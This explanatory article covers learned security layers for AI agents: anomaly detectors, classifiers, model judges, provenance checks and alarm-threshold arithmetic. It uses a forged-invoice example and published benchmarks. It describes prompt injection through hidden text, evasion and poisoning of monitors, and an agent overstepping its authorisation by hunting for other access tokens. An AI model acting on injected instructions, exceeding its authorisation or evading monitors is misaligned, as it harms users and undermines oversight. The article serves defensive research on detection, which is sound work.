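# Learned anomaly detection and automatic policy tuning for AI agent security, and how they fail

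## What a learned security layer for AI agents does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A person states the task in plain language, and the model works through it in a loop (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). The tools may include a web browser, a command shell, an email account or a database, so a wrong step can delete files, leak data or move money. A learned security layer is software that uses machine learning to limit such damage. One part monitors the agent's activity for dangerous behaviour, and another writes or adjusts the rules on what the agent may do.

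An alternative is to ask a person before every risky step. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve nearly every prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### One session

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to pay the December invoice from a supplier, Northgate. The agent can search email, query the company's supplier database and send payments. Its session might run like this:

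| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_email(query: "Northgate invoice December") | One message, with an invoice for €1,840 |
| 2 | query_database(table: "suppliers", name: "Northgate") | Bank account ending in 4471 |
| 3 | send_payment(account: "...4471", amount: 1840) | Payment accepted |

Each row shows the tool name and arguments of one tool call, which is a request by the agent to run a tool. The trace records the whole session: the user's message, the tool calls and their results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, reports that some logs also hold the time and cost of each step, the reasoning that the model wrote down, and the permissions that applied. Without the permissions, a payment looks the same in a log whether or not the user had the right to order it.

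A policy is the set of rules for which tool calls an agent may make and under what conditions. This office might let its agent read supplier records freely, but allow a payment only if the account matches the supplier's record and the amount is below €5,000. The rule for reading supplier records is an allow-rule, which means that every action matching its pattern runs without review.

### Where the danger comes from

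Suppose the email in step 1 contains a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI reader that Northgate has changed banks and gives a new account number. An agent that follows the line would send the payment to a thief. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in content an agent reads in order to redirect it. Criminals already attempt it. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for around $88,000 that the firm Sublime Security observed in October 2026, with invisible text aimed at email-reading agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

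An agent can also do harm with no attacker present. Anthropic distinguishes three such causes:

- **Overeager actions.** The agent takes a step to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, or in the invoice session confuse two suppliers with similar names.
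- **A model with aims of its own.** Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

Blocking the action prevents the harm in all of these cases, but the traces differ. An injection leaves hostile text in the tool results, whereas every step of an overeager action looks like sensible problem-solving, and the only problem is that nobody authorised it. A detector therefore needs the user's request as input, as well as the agent's actions.

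### Why rules written in advance fit badly

Computer security has long relied on least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage if the program fails or an intruder takes it over. The principle suits phone apps reasonably well, because a developer builds each app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses permissions to match, and the user sees those permissions at installation.

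An agent has no such developer and no fixed set of tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the account. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. Wiping the agent's working memory before predicting a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the new policy must be predicted from inputs that include untrusted text.

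Even a complete request does not determine which permissions an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent may discover that it needs a resource only after seeing intermediate results. Two ways of reaching the same goal can also differ in what they expose. For example, an agent preparing a report could process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party.

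Agents need to follow some instructions that come from outside. For example, an agent has to follow a new tool's documentation to use the tool. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information and authority. An agent may legitimately take an invoice amount from a supplier's email, but that doesn't mean it can treat the email as approval for a new bank account.

Fixed rules are still useful. The office's rule on matching accounts would stop the forged bank details however the thief worded the email, as long as the thief could not alter the supplier database. Fixed rules work less well for tasks nobody foresaw, where strict rules block useful work and loose ones let harm through.

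### Two learned jobs and the loop between them

A learned security layer uses machine learning to detect suspicious behaviour and to tune policies. A detector is a learned model that scores a trace or an action as normal or suspicious. A policy tuner is any automatic process that writes, tightens or loosens a policy based on data or model judgement. A detector's score concerns one event, whereas a new rule applies to every later session until someone removes it.

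In a running system the two jobs form a loop:

1. Logging software records each session as a trace.
2. The detector scores the trace, or each proposed action.
3. The system acts on the score. It may alert a person, or it may use a permission gate, a model that allows or blocks an action before it runs, which is now standard on several Claude Code plans according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.
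4. The policy tuner revises the rules in the light of the scores and of what reviewers decided.
5. The agent works under the revised rules, and its new sessions become the next batch of logs.

Step 5 distinguishes this from an ordinary alarm. Suppose the detector flags every first payment to a new supplier, and the accountants approve forty of them in a row. The policy tuner adds an allow-rule for first payments under €2,000. From then on, nobody reviews those payments, and they enter the logs as ordinary business. The detector's baseline, its learned picture of normal behaviour, shifts to include them. The rule saves the accountants tedious work if it is sound, but if it is wrong, the reviews that would have exposed the error have stopped.

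Even without an attacker, the loop can produce drift, a growing gap between what a policy or detector does and what its owners intended. An attacker can also use poisoning, which corrupts the data the system learns from, or evasion, which shapes harmful behaviour so that a trained detector scores it as normal.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the office tries a detector on 1,000 recorded sessions, of which it knows 100 to be dangerous.

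| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous sessions that it lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous, here 90 out of 135, or about 67%. Unlike the other rates, precision depends on how common dangerous sessions are in the data. The same measures apply to single actions.

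All of these numbers also depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless work. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Using the detector still requires someone to choose a threshold.

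Many tests of hijacked agents use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with simulated office, chat, travel and banking environments. It pairs 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to make 629 security cases. Fixed code checks whether the attack succeeded by inspecting the environment afterwards. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of task and attack.

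### Three kinds of detection

**Anomaly detection** learns what normal traces look like and flags departures from them. In principle it needs no examples of attacks. If every past payment went to an account in the supplier database, it would flag a payment to an unlisted account, even a legitimate payment to a supplier nobody has entered yet. One such system, TraceAegis, builds graphs from agents' traces and checks new traces against learned templates. It reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, above 0.94. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), it needs labelled templates for each scenario to reach that score, which makes it somewhat less appealing.

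**Supervised classification** learns from traces that people have labelled as dangerous or harmless. Results vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* cites one classifier that used 16 features of each trace and reached up to 98% detection. It cites another, tested on 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data, which makes it of little use whatever its recall.

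**Model judgement** means asking a language model whether the agent's behaviour fits the task, as AlignmentCheck does in a set of defences called LlamaFirewall. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), AlignmentCheck reasons over the whole trace with a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. Such a judge can detect that the user asked to pay Northgate but the payment went elsewhere, even if that particular fraud is new to it. However, each check requires another model call, and a judge that reads the thief's email may be manipulated by it too. Debenedetti and colleagues kept language models out of AgentDojo's scoring because a strong injection might hijack the evaluator along with the agent.

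The categories overlap in practice. The detector TrajAD, for example, is a language model that its developers trained on labelled traces.

### An older dispute

Learning normal behaviour is a much older idea than language models. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, based on the hypothesis that break-ins show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records. Her design kept statistical profiles of users' normal behaviour and flagged deviations. One of her tests raises an alarm when a measurement is more than *d* standard deviations from its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of normal values are that far from the mean, whatever their distribution, so *d* = 4 gives a false positive rate of at most 6.25%. With this setting, if the office's payments average €900 with a standard deviation of €300, the test flags anything above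 €2,100. The forged Northgate payment of €1,840 would pass because the amount is below that threshold and only the account is wrong.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators of real networks so rarely used anomaly detection despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding novel attacks. A spam filter does well because it trains on many examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and treats everything else as suspect, which is safe only if the training data cover all normal activity. Network traffic was far too varied for that. They also stressed the consequences of errors and the "semantic gap", meaning that an operator who learns that something is unusual still has to work out whether it is harmful. They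 recommended using machine learning on narrower targets, with a clear account of the threat.

Much of this carries over to agents, whose legitimate work is at least as varied as network traffic. Unlike Denning's profiles, a language model can compare the meaning of a request with that of a payment. That plausibly narrows the semantic gap, but it does not mean the model will recognise an attack unlike any in its training data.

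A learned layer also does not give the kind of guarantee that a fixed rule can. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a probabilistic monitor might correctly deny unauthorised access 99% of the time and still leave an attacker the remaining 1% to exploit. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. Anthropic considers its own permission gate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. A learned layer also adds new risks, including rules that loosen by themselves and training data that an attacker can reach, so anyone considering one needs to weigh these against the risks it removes.

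## Building a detector from recorded agent behaviour

Building a detector means deciding what to log, how to turn a session into numbers, which model to train on them and where to get labels. The choice of what to log matters most, because no model can recover information that was never logged.

### What to log

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool descriptions, requests and results. A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, can copy this traffic without changing the agent. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) collected the logs for *TraceAegis* this way because people who monitor an agent often cannot see its full instructions or reasoning.

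A gateway log records the tool calls and their results, but not the user's message. In the invoice session, the request to pay Northgate would show up only indirectly, through the search terms. Overeager actions are therefore hard to detect from this log alone.

A fuller log also records the provenance of each argument, meaning where its value came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds two fields to the input form of every tool, where the agent names the source of each value and states whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes both fields before the tool runs. These entries may be wrong, because the agent fills them in itself and an injection may have misled it. Sequeira and colleagues check the claimed sources against the text of earlier responses, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

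### Turning a session into numbers

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Sultan Zavrak represents each session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. One kind of edge joins consecutive calls, and another joins two calls when text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. In the invoice session, the second kind of edge could link the database query to the payment, because the account number passes from one to the other.

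Each node also needs a description in numbers, and Zavrak compared two kinds:

- **Metadata** consists of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text that changes unpredictably when any character changes.
- **Content** consists of sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each call gets 384 numbers for its arguments and 384 for its response.

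The embeddings cover only the first 512 characters of each text, so a hidden instruction at the bottom of a long email would not affect them.

### Which model to train

Zavrak's main test data came from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark with 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar for events in a given hour. The data contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, the benchmark replaces a tool's input, its output or both with prepared values. An attack might change the file path the agent requested, or change a safety check's result from "false" to "true".

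Zavrak trained each model on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. With metadata alone, a graph neural network called GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. With content embeddings it reached 0.917. A graph neural network updates the numbers for each node by mixing in those of its neighbours, so it can use the order of calls and the flow of data between them. Simpler models did as well or better on the same content:

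| Model, with content features | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. Its input was pooled embeddings, the average and maximum of each embedding value across all calls in the session. Pooling discards the order of the calls and every edge in the graph, but XGBoost still beat the best graph network by almost six points. So nearly all of the useful signal in this benchmark was in the text.

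That result depends on the kind of attack. RAS-Eval's attacks mostly change the values that pass through a call rather than which tools the agent calls, so they leave little sign in the metadata. An injection that made a calendar agent send email would presumably also show up in the tool names.

Recall also varied with how much the attack altered. In one run with GraphSAGE, the detector caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, 81.8% of those that altered only the output, and 36.8% (21 of 57) of those that altered only the input. Zavrak explains that replacing a single file path or document number barely changes the embedding, so the change can fall within normal variation. The input-only sample is small and the figure is not for XGBoost, but this category is the closest to a payment with the wrong account number.

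### Recognising tasks instead of attacks

Researchers usually split their data at random into training and test sets. When Zavrak did this, sessions from the same task could appear in both sets, and the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with the same features and training procedure.

How Fu and colleagues built the benchmark helps explain the jump. They wrote two attack templates for each of 29 tools and applied them in every possible combination. A task that uses *n* tools has 2*n* templates to include or leave out, which gives up to 2²ⁿ − 1 attacked versions. A task with one tool has at most 3, and a task with three tools has up to 63. Each task has at most about eight harmless sessions, one for each language model that ran it. A detector that recognises a three-tool task from its tool names can therefore label the session "attacked" and usually be right, without having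 learned anything about attacks. This works much less well on tasks that were not in its training data.

This problem affected content features less. A graph network that used them scored 0.992 on random splits and 0.891 on task-disjoint splits, in which no task appears in both training and testing. An office buying a detector should ask which kind of split produced the advertised score, because its tasks will not be in the vendor's training data.

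Task-disjoint splits still leave a shortcut, because Fu and colleagues used the same attack text for a given tool in every task. A test session on a new task can therefore contain attack text from the training data, so XGBoost's score of 0.975 may overstate how well it would handle newly written attacks. The test set is also small, at about 16 tasks, and the metadata score had a standard deviation of 0.106 across three runs.

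Another limit is that all the attacked sessions came from a single model, GLM-4-Flash, while eight language models ran the harmless ones. A detector could partly learn to recognise GLM-4-Flash's writing style. Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify GLM-4-Flash among the harmless sessions and found that it could not, with an AUROC of 0.41. He acknowledges that the embeddings might still identify it. There were too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions to run the test on that model alone.

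### A harder set of sessions

The second dataset came from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to generate 1,000 traces involving more than 2,000 tools. People then checked the traces. Zavrak could use 502 safe traces and 497 unsafe ones. His best result was an AUROC of 0.784, from a random forest that caught 61% of the unsafe traces and flagged 21% of the safe ones.

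ATBench is hard for several reasons. Li and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so recognising the scenario helps a detector little. In some traces, something that looks harmless at first causes damage several turns later. Most sessions also have just two or three tool calls, which gives a detector little text to analyse.

Large language models struggled with ATBench too, so the weak scores are not peculiar to embeddings and decision trees. GPT-5.4, the best judge that Li and colleagues tested in April 2026, caught 87.1% of the unsafe traces with a precision of 68.5%, which implies it flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Li and colleagues also caution against treating their synthetic traces as equivalent to those of deployed agents, so a score of 0.784 does not predict how well a detector would work in an office.

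### One changed account number

Suppose a thief sends a careful copy of Northgate's usual invoice. The layout, amount and wording are the same, but the account number ends in 9026 instead of 4471. The agent searches the email, queries the supplier database as usual, and then pays the account printed on the invoice. These are the features that would change:

| Feature | Effect of the forged number |
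|---|---|
| Tool names, order and number of calls | None |
| Length of each response | None |
| Hash of the payment's arguments | Changes, as it does with every new invoice |
| Embedding of the payment's arguments | Shifts slightly |
| Embedding of the email | Shifts slightly, or not at all if the number comes after character 512 |
| Data-flow edge from the database query to the payment | Disappears, if it was there before |
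| Recorded source of the account number | Changes from the supplier database to an email |

The lost edge is the most informative change in Zavrak's graph, because it means the payment no longer uses the account in the company's records. But the two calls are consecutive, so an ordinary sequence edge still joins them. XGBoost, the strongest model in his tests, does not receive the edges. Its input is a long list of numbers, which would differ only slightly from those of a genuine session. A legitimate invoice from another supplier would probably change them more.

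A programmer could add the office's rule on matching accounts as another feature, whose value would change from yes to no. But somebody has to think of this comparison in advance, and of a similar one for every other tool. TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both try to extract such relationships from recorded sessions, in different ways.

### Deriving constraints from normal traces

TraceAegis learns from traces of normal work and turns them into constraints on the order of calls and on the circumstances in which they make sense. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments:

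1. An algorithm gives each tool a level, based on the earliest position at which it appears in normal traces. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools, end up on the same level.
2. The algorithm cuts each trace into short units. A visit that led to both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule for it, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
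4. The model merges rules that share the same sequence of tools. Knee pain and arm pain now both lead to orthopaedics. The model drops conditions that appear in only a few cases.
5. When a new trace arrives, the system splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit follows a sequence absent from the normal traces.
6. If every sequence is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit the rule. A referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain fails here.

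Without the splitting, the F1 score in the clinic test fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with one language model and from 0.965 to 0.756 with another, because the rules mixed up several kinds of visit.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces followed unfamiliar sequences, and the rest followed familiar ones with the wrong content. With its two strongest language models, TraceAegis caught 93% to 97% of the abnormal traces.

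The paper gives precision and recall but no false positive rate. If the test used 300 normal traces, which fits the published accuracy figures, the two strongest models flagged 3% to 8% of legitimate sessions, and Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, flagged 36% of those for the clinic. The quality of the learned rules therefore depends heavily on the model that writes and applies them.

Liu and colleagues also ran the system during a security exercise at a technology company. It caught 132 of 140 sessions in which the testers had tampered with the agent's sequence of steps. In one of these sessions, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. Liu and colleagues do not report how many normal sessions the system flagged during the exercise.

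Both benchmark agents follow a fixed procedure, which suits a method that flags unfamiliar sequences. An office agent has no fixed procedure, so the method would probably flag its first legitimate attempt at any new kind of task.

The forged invoice would pass step 5 because it produces the usual sequence of calls. It would also pass step 6 if the language model had written a rule such as "invoice found and supplier in the database", but a rule that tied the payment to the account on file could stop it. The prompt for step 6 also makes the matching deliberately loose. Two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items is similar, even if other items are extra or missing. This avoids false alarms over wording but makes a single wrong detail easier to miss.

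### Bounding an agent by the source of its data

Agent-Sentry uses the recorded source of each argument. An injected action usually needs a value that the attacker supplied, such as an account number or an email address. The attacker can word the injection in any way, but the value still has to enter through a source the attacker can write to.

Sequeira and colleagues first sort the tools. Some only retrieve information, and others act on the world. Among the retrieval tools, those that read the company's own records count as trusted, and those that read incoming email or web pages count as untrusted. Each proposed action then goes through up to three layers:

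1. **A classifier.** XGBoost receives 17 features of the action, such as the share of its arguments that came from untrusted sources and the number of retrievals before it. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The system allows the action if this is below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards, and passes anything in between to the next layer.
2. **A list of known values.** The system keeps the recipients, account numbers and similar details that appeared in earlier legitimate sessions. It allows the action if the values are on the list and come from a trusted source.
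3. **A language model as judge.** The judge receives the user's request, the proposed action and short excerpts of the untrusted text, and decides whether the action fits the request.

The payment in the forged invoice session has two arguments, the amount and the account, and both come from the email. In a genuine session only the amount does, so the forgery raises the share of arguments from an untrusted source from half to all. That increase is a much clearer signal than a small shift in an embedding.

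The same signal also appears in legitimate work. In an example from Sequeira and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number that the company has never used. The first two layers cannot settle this case, so it goes to the judge. The judge looks for commands in places that should contain only information, such as a line at the end of a bill that tells the reader to use another account. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this will not reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the normal place. Agent-Sentry would probably detect something unusual about the forged Northgate invoice but might still approve the payment.

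For their main test, Sequeira and colleagues generated 3,299 harmless traces and 2,081 successful injections across seven agents. They also tested on the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark. One version of the system replaces XGBoost in the first layer with combinations of hand-written checks.

| Test | First layer | Harmless sessions allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
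| Their own benchmark, on held-out traces | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Their own benchmark, on held-out traces | Hand-written checks | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, no traces from them in training | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, no traces from them in training | Hand-written checks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same traces for fitting and testing | Hand-written checks | 95.1% | 94.3% |

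The figures in the paper's abstract come from the last row, where the system had already processed every test trace. On unfamiliar tasks, the XGBoost version blocked more than a third of legitimate sessions, and more than half for the shopping agent.

Sequeira and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how users phrase requests in the older benchmarks, where they tell the agent to read a file and pay the bill without naming the account or the amount. They argue that real users would normally state at least one of these details. Some surely would, but looking up the details is one of the main reasons to use an agent, and the request to pay Northgate's December invoice leaves out both.

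Speed is less of a concern because only 3.1% of decisions on Agent-Sentry's own benchmark reached the judge. Each call to the judge takes about 1.2 seconds, so the average delay was under a tenth of a second per session. Agent-Sentry also decides before an action runs, whereas Zavrak's detector needs the complete session and would flag the forged payment only after it had gone through.

### What labels the detector needs

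The three systems need different labels. Zavrak's classifiers need sessions marked as harmless or attacked. Agent-Sentry's XGBoost layer needs a label for every action, so it also learns from examples of successful attacks, despite its emphasis on legitimate behaviour. Sequeira and colleagues could label these automatically because they had planted the attacks and knew what each was meant to achieve. A company looking through its own logs doesn't have this information.

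TraceAegis only needs someone to vouch that a set of traces is normal, although each new agent needs its own set. This is much less work, but any attack in the set becomes part of the baseline.

Zavrak also tested whether training on harmless sessions could reduce the number of labels needed. He first trained a graph network to match altered copies of the same session, using only harmless sessions, and then trained it further on labelled data. With a tenth of the labels, this network reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for one trained only on the labelled data. With all the labels, the two were about equal, at 0.939 and 0.944. A few hundred labelled sessions therefore improved detection more than the extra training on harmless sessions did.

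Zavrak says 10% of the labels are enough to reach roughly 85% or more of the AUROC achieved with all of them. This overstates the result because random guessing already scores 0.5. With 10% of the labels, the detector's improvement over random guessing was about two thirds of its improvement with all of them.

The mix of training examples matters as well as their number. The classifier with the 66.7% false positive rate comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025). Del Rosario trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for recording what software does. The test used only 30 traces. The model cleared none of the 15 harmless ones, labelling ten malicious and five "suspicious". With so few traces, the true rate of "malicious" labels on harmless traces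 could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

The model made these mistakes on ordinary work. It labelled as data theft a sequence that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. It treated a check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust the system's resources. Yet it had answered 74% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice security test, so knowledge of attacks was not enough for it to recognise harmless activity.

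Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates were 90% about attacks. That estimate looks high, since nearly a fifth of the examples came from datasets about how helpful an answer is. But harmless multi-step workflows were scarce, and he concludes that the model learned to treat any sequence of actions as a threat. He then tried a new prompt, which explained that most business workflows are harmless and included a reporting task as an example, but the results did not change. Only retraining on a more balanced set could confirm that the data was the cause, and he left that for later work.

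An office that trains its own detector would therefore need many examples of its everyday work, including month-end reports, backups and other routine jobs that move a lot of data. Attack examples are easier to generate in bulk, so this imbalance is an easy mistake to repeat.

### The price of reading everything

Content features work only if the detector reads whatever the agent reads. In the office, this includes supplier emails, bank details and anything else a search returns. The training data then become a second copy of the company's sensitive material, which needs its own protection and may be kept after the originals are deleted. Zavrak notes that metadata, with its AUROC of 0.64, may be the only option where privacy rules forbid such inspection.

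Hostile text in an email may also manipulate a language model acting as a judge, whereas XGBoost receives only numbers. Sequeira and colleagues limit this risk by sending the judge only a few cases, with short excerpts marked as data, but the judge in TraceAegis has to check every session whose sequence of calls looks normal.

Provenance features, which record where a value came from, reduce the need to store the company's correspondence as training data. Software can check whether an account number came from the supplier database or from an email, record the answer and discard the text. It still has to read the email, but the stored data would be mostly counts and yes-or-no answers.

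## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

Most test sets are poor guides for setting a detector's threshold because attacks are far more common in them than in ordinary work. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In a working office, nearly every action is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones.

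### Working out the precision

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, 100 of them dangerous. Its detector has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the rates Anthropic found in tests of its permission gate.

1. The detector catches 83 of the 100 dangerous actions.
2. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is about 4,000.
3. Of roughly 4,083 alarms, 83 are real, so the precision is 2%.

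In general, if π is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. When π is tiny, the ratio of true to false alarms is close to π*r*/*f*. Halving the false positive rate doubles that ratio, while raising recall from 83% to 100% increases it by only a fifth.

A more sensitive detector, with a recall of 93.4% and a false positive rate of 8.5%, would catch about ten more dangerous actions. It would also raise about 85,000 false alarms in total, and its precision would be 0.11%. Each additional catch would come with roughly 7,800 additional false alarms.

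For half of all alarms to be real, the first detector could raise only 83 false alarms in the month. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.008%, or one harmless action in 12,000, which is about a fiftieth of its actual rate.

Stefan Axelsson applied this calculation to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson took studies of control rooms in power stations and factories to suggest that most operators stop trusting an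 alarm when about half of its warnings are false.

### Varying the share of dangerous actions

The figure of 100 dangerous actions in a million is an assumption. A company can't simply count them, because it doesn't know how many it missed. The result depends heavily on this number:

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Precision at 83% recall, 0.4% false positives | Precision at 93.4% recall, 8.5% false positives | False positive rate at which half of alarms are real (83% recall) |
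|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0008% |

Any published precision therefore depends on an assumed or measured share of attacks. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical actions, assumes 8%. The figure comes from the rate of malicious user requests, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the first detector above would have a precision of 95%, so only about one alarm in 20 would be false.

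The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work agents do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* tested a simple classifier with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the classifier would still raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, with about 12 false alarms for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% in a workplace where all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% in one where they all resembled attacks. An accounts department probably has more of these lookalikes than most departments, because its agents routinely send money to outside parties.

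### From a review budget to a threshold

A company that doesn't know what share of actions are dangerous can't choose a threshold by aiming for a certain precision, but it does know how many alarms its staff can examine. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that this capacity sets the threshold in practice. A reviewer who has 20 hours a month and needs three minutes per alarm can examine 400 alarms a month. Almost all of them will be false, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.04%. The company then scores a large set of harmless actions that the detector did not train on, and picks the threshold that only 0.04% of them exceed.

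That set of harmless cases has to be large. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that certifying a false positive rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that all 59 stayed below the threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same formula gives about 7,500 cases for a rate of 0.04%.

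The budget also has to specify whether it counts false alarms per action or per session, because a detector that checks every action has many chances to interrupt one session. Gao shows that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks if the errors are independent. Under the same assumption, 7.7% of harmless sessions with 20 actions would have at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.4% per action, and 83% would at a rate of 8.5%.

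A threshold that fits the calibration data may still fail in use. On retried tasks from AgentDojo, Gao tested monitors that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the threshold for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. New tools can cause even larger shifts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* reports that concealing all tool names from its classifier, to simulate new tools, raised the false alarm rate from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

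### Checking in two stages

A careful check by a large language model may be too slow or expensive to run on every action. A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on everything and sends only the flagged items to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded most of the picture and used more compute on the rest.

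*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If an alarm requires both stages to flag an action, and their errors are independent, the recalls multiply and so do the false positive rates. Suppose the first stage has 95% recall and 5% false positives, and the second has 90% and 2%. In the company's million actions:

| | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
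| First stage alone | 95 of 100 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Both stages | 85 or 86 of 100 | about 1,000 | 8% |

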